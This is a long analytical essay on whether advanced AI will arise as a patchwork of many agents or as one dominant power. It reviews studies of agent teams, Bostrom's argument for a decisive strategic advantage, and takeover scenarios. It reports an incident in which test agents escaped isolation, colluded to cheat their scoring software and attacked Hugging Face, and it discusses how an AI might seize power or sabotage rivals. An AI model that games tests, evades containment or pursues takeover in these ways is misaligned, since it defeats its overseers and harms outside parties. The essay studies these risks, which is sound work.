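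Agent A's job is the hardest to call narrow because, as Ngo objected to Drexler, dividing up unfamiliar tasks may require general ability. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might also form without an orchestrator, if agents buy skills directly from one another. A network that set its own goals and hired human experts only for narrow jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

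They expect a large supply of limited agents because limited agents are cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading model costs $1 to check an invoice and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while a specialised model costs 5 cents and gets 5 per cent wrong. If every mistake costs the firm F dollars, the average cost of an invoice is

1 + 0.02F with the leading model, and 0.05 + 0.05F with the specialised one.

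The specialised model saves the firm money when F is below about $32, and the leading model does when F is above that. Tomašev and colleagues think the cheaper model is the better choice for most jobs. They conclude that AGI may turn out to be a "state of affairs", meaning a mature economy of agents, rather than a single machine.

This is a good argument that cheap specialists will survive alongside a general model, but a weaker one that the network will become general first. Firms still pay for a leading model when mistakes are expensive, and that money helps fund a broader successor.

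Agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard connection to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardizes messages between agents. Without a standard, a hundred agents and a hundred tools might need 10,000 separate connectors, one for each pair, instead of 200. Tomašev and colleagues think these protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if putting an agent to work stays expensive, but if the cost falls close to zero, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

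A laboratory can test a new model before release, but nobody releases a patchwork, and there may be no particular day on which it becomes general. Tomašev and colleagues propose to look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They would monitor three things:

- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
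- how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities
- whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected group, which they call an "intelligence core"

Breadth is the hardest part of this test to meet. A team that writes only financial reports can do more than any of its members, but it is still narrow. Monitoring would also be difficult, because agents can copy themselves, disappear and work through other agents. The change could be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning work.

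### Teams against single agents

The hypothesis assumes that agents gain a lot by working together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks work. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

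Teams of agents often look better than a single agent in experiments because they get more computing power. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to match the team's total computing, and kept the tools and instructions the same. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement of agents and test.

| Test | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
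| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across all the tests, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

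The financial test closely resembles Tomašev and colleagues' example. One agent followed the news, another read official filings, a third studied the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of capacity to do it thoroughly. In Minecraft, by contrast, making a wall out of a stone called diorite takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place, and craft the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

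Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This may be the most important result for the patchwork hypothesis, because as models improve, more tasks pass that threshold and the reason to assemble a team disappears. But people also keep setting harder tasks, and teams may be useful on those until a better model arrives. The threshold is only a rough guide. Teams barely helped on command-line tasks, where a single agent's success rate was well below it, and one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where that rate was well above it.

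Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Checking by an orchestrator still seems valuable, but it improves the final result much less than the amplification figures suggest.

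These teams had no more than four agents, and the models are now at least a year old. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a newer study of larger groups of agents that build web applications, reports that each agent used the least text when there were about eight of them. Beyond that, coordination added more text than the extra help saved. If every agent has to talk to every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and 719,400 for 1,200. The study measured how much text the agents used, so it does not show that larger teams built worse applications.

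Neither study is good evidence that combining narrow systems produces a general one. Kim and colleagues built their teams from general language models and gave them different roles. Their financial result supports dividing up the work, but it doesn't show whether systems that could each do only one job would have done as well.

### What copies can do that colleagues cannot

The patchwork hypothesis is about how AGI might arise. In *From AGI to ASI*, another group at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AGI already exists and asks how superintelligence (ASI) might follow. The group describes four routes, which could all operate at once: more scaling, a new basic method, recursive improvement in which AI speeds up AI research, and large groups of agents. By its standard, a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who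 spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in a tenth of the time.

A group of agents might meet that standard through numbers alone. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better chips multiply the available computing power by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. The combined factor is 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, a developer could run 10 billion copies of a system for every copy it runs today, which is more than one for each living person. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given system to fall at least fourfold every year, or about a millionfold in ten years. Both figures assume the trends last and larger models do not use up the gains.

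Human organisations of that size are slow and quarrelsome. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why copies of one model might do better:

- As with Hanson's ems, a new copy already knows everything the original knew.
- The copies may all have the same goals, which removes much of the need for supervision and bargaining.
- They can exchange information far faster than people can talk, and share what they learn directly by averaging the changes to their networks.
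- One coordinator could deal with every worker personally.

The last point would change how an organisation is structured. If a human manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs four levels of management and 1,111 managers. Managers at each level summarise what they hear from below, and each summary loses information. A coordinator that could read all 10,000 workers' reports would need no levels in between.

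But copies also have the same blind spots, which is why Drexler wanted critics with different training. Suppose each of five reviewers overlooks one serious error in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given error about three times in 10,000, but if they are copies that overlook exactly the same errors, they will all miss it one time in five. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. Human groups do well partly because their members can work in parallel and partly because they have different skills. Today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, since their specialisation often amounts to different instructions for the same model.

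If agents did develop real specialisation, it could lead to more specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, however many books he owned. Similarly, specialised agents could free up computing power, which the group could use for further specialists. Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and say it is unclear whether it will be a major or minor force in AI.

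They also list seven things that could slow or stop the passage to superintelligence, by any of the four routes:

| Friction | Why it might slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material to train on | Simulations, practice on tasks, material that models produce |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
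| Method | Large neural networks may be unable to reach AGI | New methods, perhaps with help from AI |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Better hypotheses, so fewer experiments |
| Concepts | Models learn human concepts and may not form their own | Larger groups, learning from direct experience |
| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly and reliably score superhuman work | AI that helps people to evaluate |
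| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Commercial pressure and rivalry between states |

Evaluation looks especially difficult for a group, because an orchestrator has to decide which of its agents' answers to use. If it can't recognise the best one, generating many more answers won't help much. Groups also spend more effort on communication as they grow, and a false but persuasive message can spread from agent to agent.

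### Intelligence that grows like a city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that this explosion will involve billions of people and eventually trillions of agents, in groups that keep forming and dissolving. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". They call the idea of a single mind improving itself until it far surpasses everyone "almost certainly wrong".

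Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. Primates became more intelligent as they came to live in larger groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let them organise work that no individual understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep accounts of grain without knowing what the whole system did for the economy. They conclude that every earlier jump in intelligence produced a new kind of group rather than a better brain.

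History supports the idea that capability comes from cooperation within groups. It gives less support to the idea that no single power would dominate, because groups that gained new abilities often dominated those that did not. Humans cooperated with one another, for example, and chimpanzees now live where people allow them to. The comparison with a city has the same weakness. Nobody plans all of a city's growth, and its residents pursue different aims, but most cities still have a government and a police force.

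Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied what models write while they work on a problem. (This is not the Kim who compared teams with single agents.) They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models that do not reason at length. They used another model to check the results for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and resolved disagreements.

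The reasoning models' notes read much more like a discussion. Questions followed by answers appeared in DeepSeek-R1's notes about 35 percentage points more often than in those of the ordinary model built on the same base, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for text length. In the notes on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives, including that of a sceptic who kept checking the assumptions.

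That shows only that conversation and good reasoning occur together. Kim and colleagues tested whether one causes the other in a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity in the model that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model had to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles normally, 54.8 per cent with the pattern strengthened and 23.8 per cent with it weakened.

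In a further experiment, small models were trained with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for conversation. Their outputs still began to include self-questioning. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

The experiments are fairly convincing evidence that a model reasons better when it challenges its own ideas. It is more doubtful that the model contains a "society". Kim and colleagues tested the judging model on transcripts of real debates, and it was good at counting the speakers. But those debates did have several speakers, so the test does not show that a model which writes "wait, that can't be right" contains more than one. Strengthening the pattern also made the model verify its work and change course more often, so some of the benefit came from ordinary carefulness.

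Even if the voices were real in some sense, we could infer little from them about the number of actors in the world, because they all run on one network, belong to one owner and produce one answer. A judge who argues both sides of a case in her head still gives a single verdict. The result may even count against Evans and colleagues, because if one model can get the benefits of a debate on its own, a company does not need independent partners to get them.

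Philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo offer a better argument for groups in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They argue that breakthroughs tend to come from researchers who think differently. Their example is stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. If everyone had reasoned the same way, they might have abandoned the idea. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals at a hard problem because one member can continue where another gets stuck.

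This advantage depends on variety, which copies of one model lack. But a single company could train twenty models on different material and have them criticise one another, just as one owner could have all of Szabo's specialised machines.

### Who would control a collective

Evans and colleagues recognize that having many agents does not automatically produce a balance of power, so they recommend building one through institutions that check each other. For example, a labour ministry's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, while the courts' AI checks the executive's software. They borrow the principle from the founders of the United States, who held that no power should regulate itself. A government or company that controlled most of the agents would have strong reason to resist such checks.

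Tomašev and colleagues describe how one group of agents in a market might gain so many resources that it outcompetes the rest, then use those resources to resist correction. Firms with better software for coordinating agents could also gain an advantage over firms without it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power and limits on how much any agent, owner or group may hold.

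Somebody would have to enforce those limits. Tomašev and colleagues want a registry that links every agent to a legal owner, automatic brakes for emergencies and overseers who can halt the market. Whoever took over these controls could use them against everyone else, and they think either powerful people or the patchwork itself might do so. Drexler's plan for defence had a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having several independent overseers, but admit that nobody has solved the problem of keeping them honest.

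### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without anyone's permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

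Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. The agents wanted to trick the scoring software into giving them a pass. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat within four hours but then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

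The agents soon organised themselves. At first most messages were questions and requests, but later the agents mainly shared information and ideas. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. The agents also agreed on signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another.

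METR's investigators had access to around 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, far too many to read in six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period they could study and could remove confidential details. The rough size of the group seems reliable, but the details of who directed whom are less certain.

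There is a good case that these agents were one actor. They had a common aim, divided up the work and reached goals that METR says none of them could have reached alone. Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". An agent that cared only about its own score would have left those risks to others.

But the agents shared an aim because they faced the same problem. Each had its own task, and they worked together because a general way to cheat would help them all. They did not all run on the same model. The leading coordinator sent only a small share of the assignments, and METR describes nothing that would have let it force other agents to obey. No one can tell how united the agents were from the 500 that stayed out of the attack, because many of those may have stopped running before it began. The episode resembles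 a wildcat strike, in which workers with the same employer and grievance organise without a union. They can act as one for several days, but nobody has the authority to commit them to anything longer.

The group was a small patchwork under the test that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because it did something its members could not do alone. It was not patchwork AGI, because METR observed this in only one field and the members were already fairly general models.

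OpenAI owned all of these agents and supplied the computers they ran on, but for several days it did not control what they did together. A developer with a million copies of a model may therefore find that they work together but disobey it. That makes Shulman's loyal army of copies harder to obtain than it seemed. The agents did not gain lasting power either. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of the activity ended when their runs did.

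## Bostrom's argument from a head start to a single world authority

To rule anything, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, or its owner, would have to get so far ahead that nobody could switch it off or outmatch it. Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that this could happen in chapters 4 and 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He spreads the argument over some thirty pages and qualifies it often, but its main line has seven steps:

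1. A machine's intelligence rises at a speed equal to the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement.
2. When a machine reaches roughly human ability, its resistance will probably be low.
3. The effort will grow, first because the project attracts money and people, and later because the machine does most of the work itself.
4. The machine will therefore probably go from human level to superintelligence within a few years at most, and perhaps within days.
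5. Rival projects are usually months or years apart, so the first to finish may be far more capable than the second.
6. A large enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would allow its holder to dominate the world completely.
7. An AI with that advantage would probably use it to disable its rivals and form a singleton.

Bostrom starts from a machine that already has general ability, so he leaves open whether narrow systems could produce one. His argument mainly concerns whether such a machine could become a single dominant power. The machine need not have a human-like mind, since it could be a brain emulation or an AI of any other design.

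### Effort and resistance

Bostrom writes the first step as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is design effort, weighted by its quality, and *recalcitrance* is resistance to improvement. The speed of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Recalcitrance can change as the work goes on. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the edges go quickly and the middle slowly, but the last pieces are easy because few gaps remain.

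The effort comes from the machine, the project's staff and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which the machine starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in intelligence noticeably increases the effort that goes into the next one. If the machine supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence I grows exponentially.

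Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls. In Bostrom's example, a constant outside effort c doubles the machine's intelligence every 18 months until crossover. A constant effort can only do that if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. After crossover, the machine's own effort counts too, so

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that less than five. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the formula's result becomes infinite. Bostrom accepts that physical limits would intervene first. The example also favors his case by assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling throughout. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, a machine that supplied all its own effort would improve by the same amount every month, so there would be no explosion.

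Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance at human level, meaning that a machine at that level would be easy to improve. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at a computer's speed, could read the Library of Congress in weeks. A project whose program ran on a desktop computer could buy thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars. Bostrom also imagined a machine that combines narrow skills with general reasoning. As long as the general part does every job worse than the specialised parts, improving it makes no visible difference to the machine's performance. Once it overtakes them, the whole machine improves as fast as the general part does.

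Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, restated this half of the argument in *Superintelligence 6* and said she did not think it held. One commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the Internet before it reached human level. Language models did learn from a large share of human writing while still well below human level, and they already run in enormous data centres, so developers have used up much of the reserve Bostrom was counting on. Some of that reserve remains, because the computers that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it.

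Grace thought the most doubtful assumption was that rapid progress before crossover would either become explosive or bring crossover close. In her example, if Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. AI now does much more of AI research than that. But Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent would be short of crossover even if the company relied on nobody else's work.

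She also questioned whether attention and money bring progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found show surprisingly little effect. She had looked at only one field, and not in depth. Money may speed up AI more because developers can buy computing power, although the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that good ideas become harder to find.

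*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) disputes the relation itself, arguing that intelligence may not be one quantity. Human intelligence covers many abilities that may improve separately, so there may be no single I to put into the equation. A machine might become brilliant at algebra without getting any better at designing AI. One reader replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once. The critique is right that high intelligence in general does not guarantee skill at AI research, but a runaway needs only the abilities that AI research uses, as in Good's original argument. Whether the machine could then take over depends a good deal on how much its other abilities improve along with them.

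### What a three-month lead is worth

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The speed matters because a lead measured in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is quick. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, but one is L months behind. If capability doubles every d months, then

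leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

For a lag of three months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Month | 3 | 8 |
| Week | 13 | about 8,000 |

Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see how far the second country usually lagged behind the first. The lag was about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. A fast takeoff would be over before a rival even one month behind had begun its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be under way at the same time. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

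With steady exponential growth, a leader that is eight times as capable as its rival stays eight times as capable. If the growth rate rises, the ratio widens. In Bostrom's 18-month example, a leader with a three-month head start is only 1.1 times as capable as its rival at crossover, but about 2 times after 15 months, 4 times after 17, and 33 times shortly before the end. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap between them grows once the first has passed the top. With diminishing returns, the ratio shrinks. If capability grew with the square of time, the same head start would make the leader 1.8 times as capable after one year and 1.1 times after five.

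A project can therefore win outright even if its rival's takeoff has already started. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with crossover in the ninth month, and the second project is six months behind. When the first becomes strongly superintelligent, the second is still three months short of crossover.

The calculation assumes that the follower cannot shorten its lag by copying, so the leader must keep its methods secret. It also assumes that both follow the same path, although a rival with more computers or a better idea might overtake the leader, and one with fewer computers might never catch up. Third, it assumes that a ratio of 8 has a definite meaning, which is true only if we specify what doubles. Eight times as many competent programmers might finish a project sooner, but eight times as much computing power may only slightly improve a forecast of next month's weather. This third assumption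 seems to me the weakest, because a leader with eight times the capability does not necessarily have eight times the power.

### Whether a leader could stay ahead

Followers usually catch up by copying the leader. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but nobody in modern times has kept an important technology secret for nearly that long. Bostrom replied that a project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it steals them, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. He also thought an AI would keep secrets better than a company does, because its parts, unlike disgruntled employees, need not have interests of their own and so no reason to join a rival. But the Hugging Face attack showed that an AI's parts can cooperate with one another without being loyal to their owner.

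Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, accepts that an AI could avoid many of the quarrels and delays of a large organisation, but doubts that this would decide the competition. Rivals may reach the same result independently, even if the leader keeps its work secret. Some rivals may also work in secret, and the leader cannot disable projects it doesn't know about. Progress may be exponential at first and then flatten, which would give slower projects time to catch up.

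Wu's best point is that resisting domination is usually easier than achieving it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody had a bomb until 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. A rival that sees such an advantage coming only has to build a deterrent. Bostrom's defenders could reply that this also takes time. Other countries were able to start their own work during the seven years between fission and the bomb, which they could not have done if the bomb had taken seven days.

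In a guest contribution to Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be worth about $10 trillion a year, still only a modest share of world output. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. New technologies normally spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves.

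One reader replied that the team would not have to outproduce everyone, since it could concentrate on military power or steal what others made. Christiano answered that governments are better than firms at taking things by force, so a firm that grew very rich would be more likely to lose its assets than to seize everyone else's. He did allow that if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy's value to most of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 per cent. A larger project would also need a smaller jump, since one that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion.

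In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a single winner is possible even without a sudden jump. He concedes that the Industrial Revolution did not produce one, because it concentrated power in a few leading nations that kept one another in check. His opponents add that nobody could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that a leader doesn't need to, because it can read everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries private. To gain a decisive advantage, it only has to add enough to what everyone knows.

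Grace also points out that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage. If its developer sells copies to thousands of customers with different aims, the copies are not one actor. Steps 5 and 6 of Bostrom's argument therefore hold only if the leader keeps its system to itself or controls every copy it sells.

Governments may not leave that choice to a company. Bostrom expected a state to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to takeoff, if the state noticed in time. He distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. For example, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the American government decided what to do with the bomb.

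### Takahashi's six constraints

Physical limits may also prevent a single winner. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four possible outcomes. Machines may never learn to act without human instructions. They may become autonomous but level off, and form an "ecosystem" too useful and interconnected to shut down. They may be able to produce a singleton, but treaties or rivalry may prevent it. Or one machine may win. For that last outcome, the machine would have to overcome or avoid six constraints:

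| Constraint | How it could stop a leader | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The machine cannot handle unfamiliar situations without instructions | Human brains can, so physics does not forbid it |
| Improving its own structure | There are too many possible designs to search | Divide the design into modules and improve them separately |
| Energy | Erasing one bit of information always costs some energy | Present chips use thousands of times the minimum |
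| New hardware | Physical experiments take as long as they take | Get more from existing hardware, or simulate where the physics is known |
| Relative advantage | Predicting rivals further ahead requires far more computing | Ignore unlikely possibilities, or make prediction less necessary |
| Locality | Signals cannot travel faster than light | Station copies where they need to react |

The constraint on relative advantage affects the lag calculation because extra computing power adds little ability to predict a rival's actions. Suppose a rival has ten options at every step. Looking n steps ahead then means examining 10ⁿ possibilities, so a machine with ten times the computing power can predict only one step further. With 8,000 times the computing power, it can predict fewer than four steps further. Takahashi concludes that a slight advantage in prediction would not make a machine safe from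 attack, and that it would need to be ahead by orders of magnitude.

AlphaGo Zero is a good argument against this, because it won by learning which moves to ignore rather than by examining every possibility. A machine with better judgment might gain much more than the formula allows. It also may not need to predict its rivals closely if it has a weapon they can't counter. But politics is less orderly than Go, and a general can invent moves that don't appear in any training data.

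Distance limits the benefit of adding more copies. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, which is slow for a machine. Copies can wait for one another's agreement and respond late, or decide alone and risk acting on different information. The delay would matter most in a contest between machines of similar speed, and little to a leader whose rivals took days to respond.

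Takahashi assumes that technology spreads and that imbalances of power normally even out, but he allows for what he calls a "frozen accident", in which one machine gets ahead by luck and makes its temporary lead permanent before the others catch up. It could do this outwardly, by taking control of most of the world's computing power, or inwardly, by repeatedly redesigning its own hardware. The inward route gets around the limits on locality, but depends on experiments and factories that take time.

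### Slow training and hostile coalitions

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2026 that a single winner is unlikely for reasons closer to present practice. His main condition for one, which follows from the lag formula, is that capability doubles in much less time than the leader's head start, and he doubts that it will. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader that is three months ahead would complete at most one generation before its rival did the same. Computers perform billions of operations a second, but large models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, so they don't fit well with Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that redesigns itself within hours.

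Millidge also thinks returns are diminishing. Under scaling laws, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger increase in resources, and steady progress in algorithms has taken a rapidly growing number of researchers. He acknowledges, as evidence on the other side, that computing power grew exponentially for decades without exponential growth in the hardware industry's workforce. Developers can also improve the software around a model without retraining it. The tests with different harnesses showed that such changes can raise a score several times over, but nobody has shown that these gains can continue indefinitely.

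A leader would then have to use its intelligence to gain control while its rivals were still improving. Elections take years, and buying every competitor would probably take more than a few months. Sabotaging rival laboratories would be faster, and Millidge suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at it.

Failing that, the leader might win gradually. In strategy games such as Civilization, a large empire has more cities, so it does more research and raises more soldiers, which lets it conquer more cities. Corruption and disloyal officials have usually held back real empires, but these might be much smaller problems for AI systems. In games against human opponents, this strategy often fails because the other players see what is happening and join forces. Millidge expects AIs to do the same, until their coalitions are roughly equal.

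If capabilities add up, Millidge's coalition of followers needs more than 2^(L/d) members to outdo the leader, where L is the followers' lag and d is the time capability takes to double. With a lag of three months, two followers are enough if capability doubles yearly, but it takes nine if it doubles monthly and more than 8,000 if it doubles weekly. Only a handful of developers are ever likely to be near the front, so the coalition works if growth is slow but fails if it is very fast. Capabilities also may not add up, just as ten average mathematicians together cannot do what one great mathematician can.

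The leader can also form a coalition. One commenter on Grace's post pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on coalitions to stop the leader, because members have to distrust the leader more than they distrust one another.

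### Why people hold back and an AI might not

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international agency would control nuclear technology and no great power could veto penalties for cheating. Stalin rejected the plan because opponents could outvote the Soviet Union, and an arms race followed.

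The Americans may not have had a decisive advantage. One reader of Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so a few bombs might not have defeated it. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been in a position to get one.

Bostrom's first explanation for restraint is that people value additional resources less as they gain more. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it. Suppose the value a government places on its territory is proportional to the square root of the area. Doubling the territory would multiply that value by about 1.4. If a failed attack would lose everything, the government should attack only if its chance of success is above about 71 per cent. An AI that valued every additional unit of territory equally would attack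 at anything above 50 per cent. If victory would instead multiply the territory by ten, the thresholds would be about 32 per cent for the government and 10 per cent for the AI.

People also follow moral rules, settle for outcomes that are good enough, and fear the unforeseen results of a revolution. An AI might have none of these inhibitions and might see the consequences more clearly. A single AI also need not fear that its own side will split, as a political movement might. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a movement with 60 per cent support that defeats the other 40 per cent and then splits.

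This comparison depends on the AI's goals. Bostrom has in mind an agent that can always use more resources to pursue its goal. Wu objects that for an AI with several goals, world domination may not be the best way to achieve any of them. Today's language models also learn from human writing and from training that rewards them for staying within limits, so they may acquire some of our reluctance to seize power along with our skills. However, the Hugging Face attack shows that such training does not always keep them within those limits.

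Even if the AI had no ambitions of its own, a human owner could use it to take power and remain in charge. Bombing Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people and cost a fortune. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could instead disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise suggests that a country with superintelligence could bring about a bloodless change of regime and would have a strong incentive to do so. Cheap and bloodless means would remove one of the main reasons for restraint, so a leader who would never order a massacre might well use them, especially if a rival was about to gain the same ability.

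### One authority or many

Bostrom does not treat a singleton as necessarily bad. Independent powers can get stuck in arms races that they would all prefer to avoid, as the great powers did after the Baruch Plan failed. A single agency could stop such a race and keep the most dangerous technologies out of reach. It might also protect things that competition erodes, such as art, leisure and human welfare. If AIs that spend everything on growth always outgrow those that spend something on these, only the first kind will remain in the long run unless somebody restrains them. Millidge, who expects many powers, shares this worry about competition among them.

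Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argues for what he calls a plural world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. In his singleton world, safety depends on the most trustworthy people reaching powerful AI first and designing the system almost perfectly, while in the plural world it depends on many people and systems that can check one another. Naam thinks history supports the plural world, because plural societies have done more for freedom and well-being, and concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He writes that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on those who would concentrate power because of it.

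The July attack has made that fear less hypothetical, though it fell far short of a takeover. Naam's historical argument is stronger than his point about hypotheticals, but it draws on a past in which no small group could kill millions. One reader asked him to imagine a great diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's checks work when defence is at least as easy as attack. Most societies survive their criminals because the police and ordinary citizens are stronger. If one person with a capable AI could make a new disease faster than everyone else could make a vaccine, wider access to AI would increase the danger.

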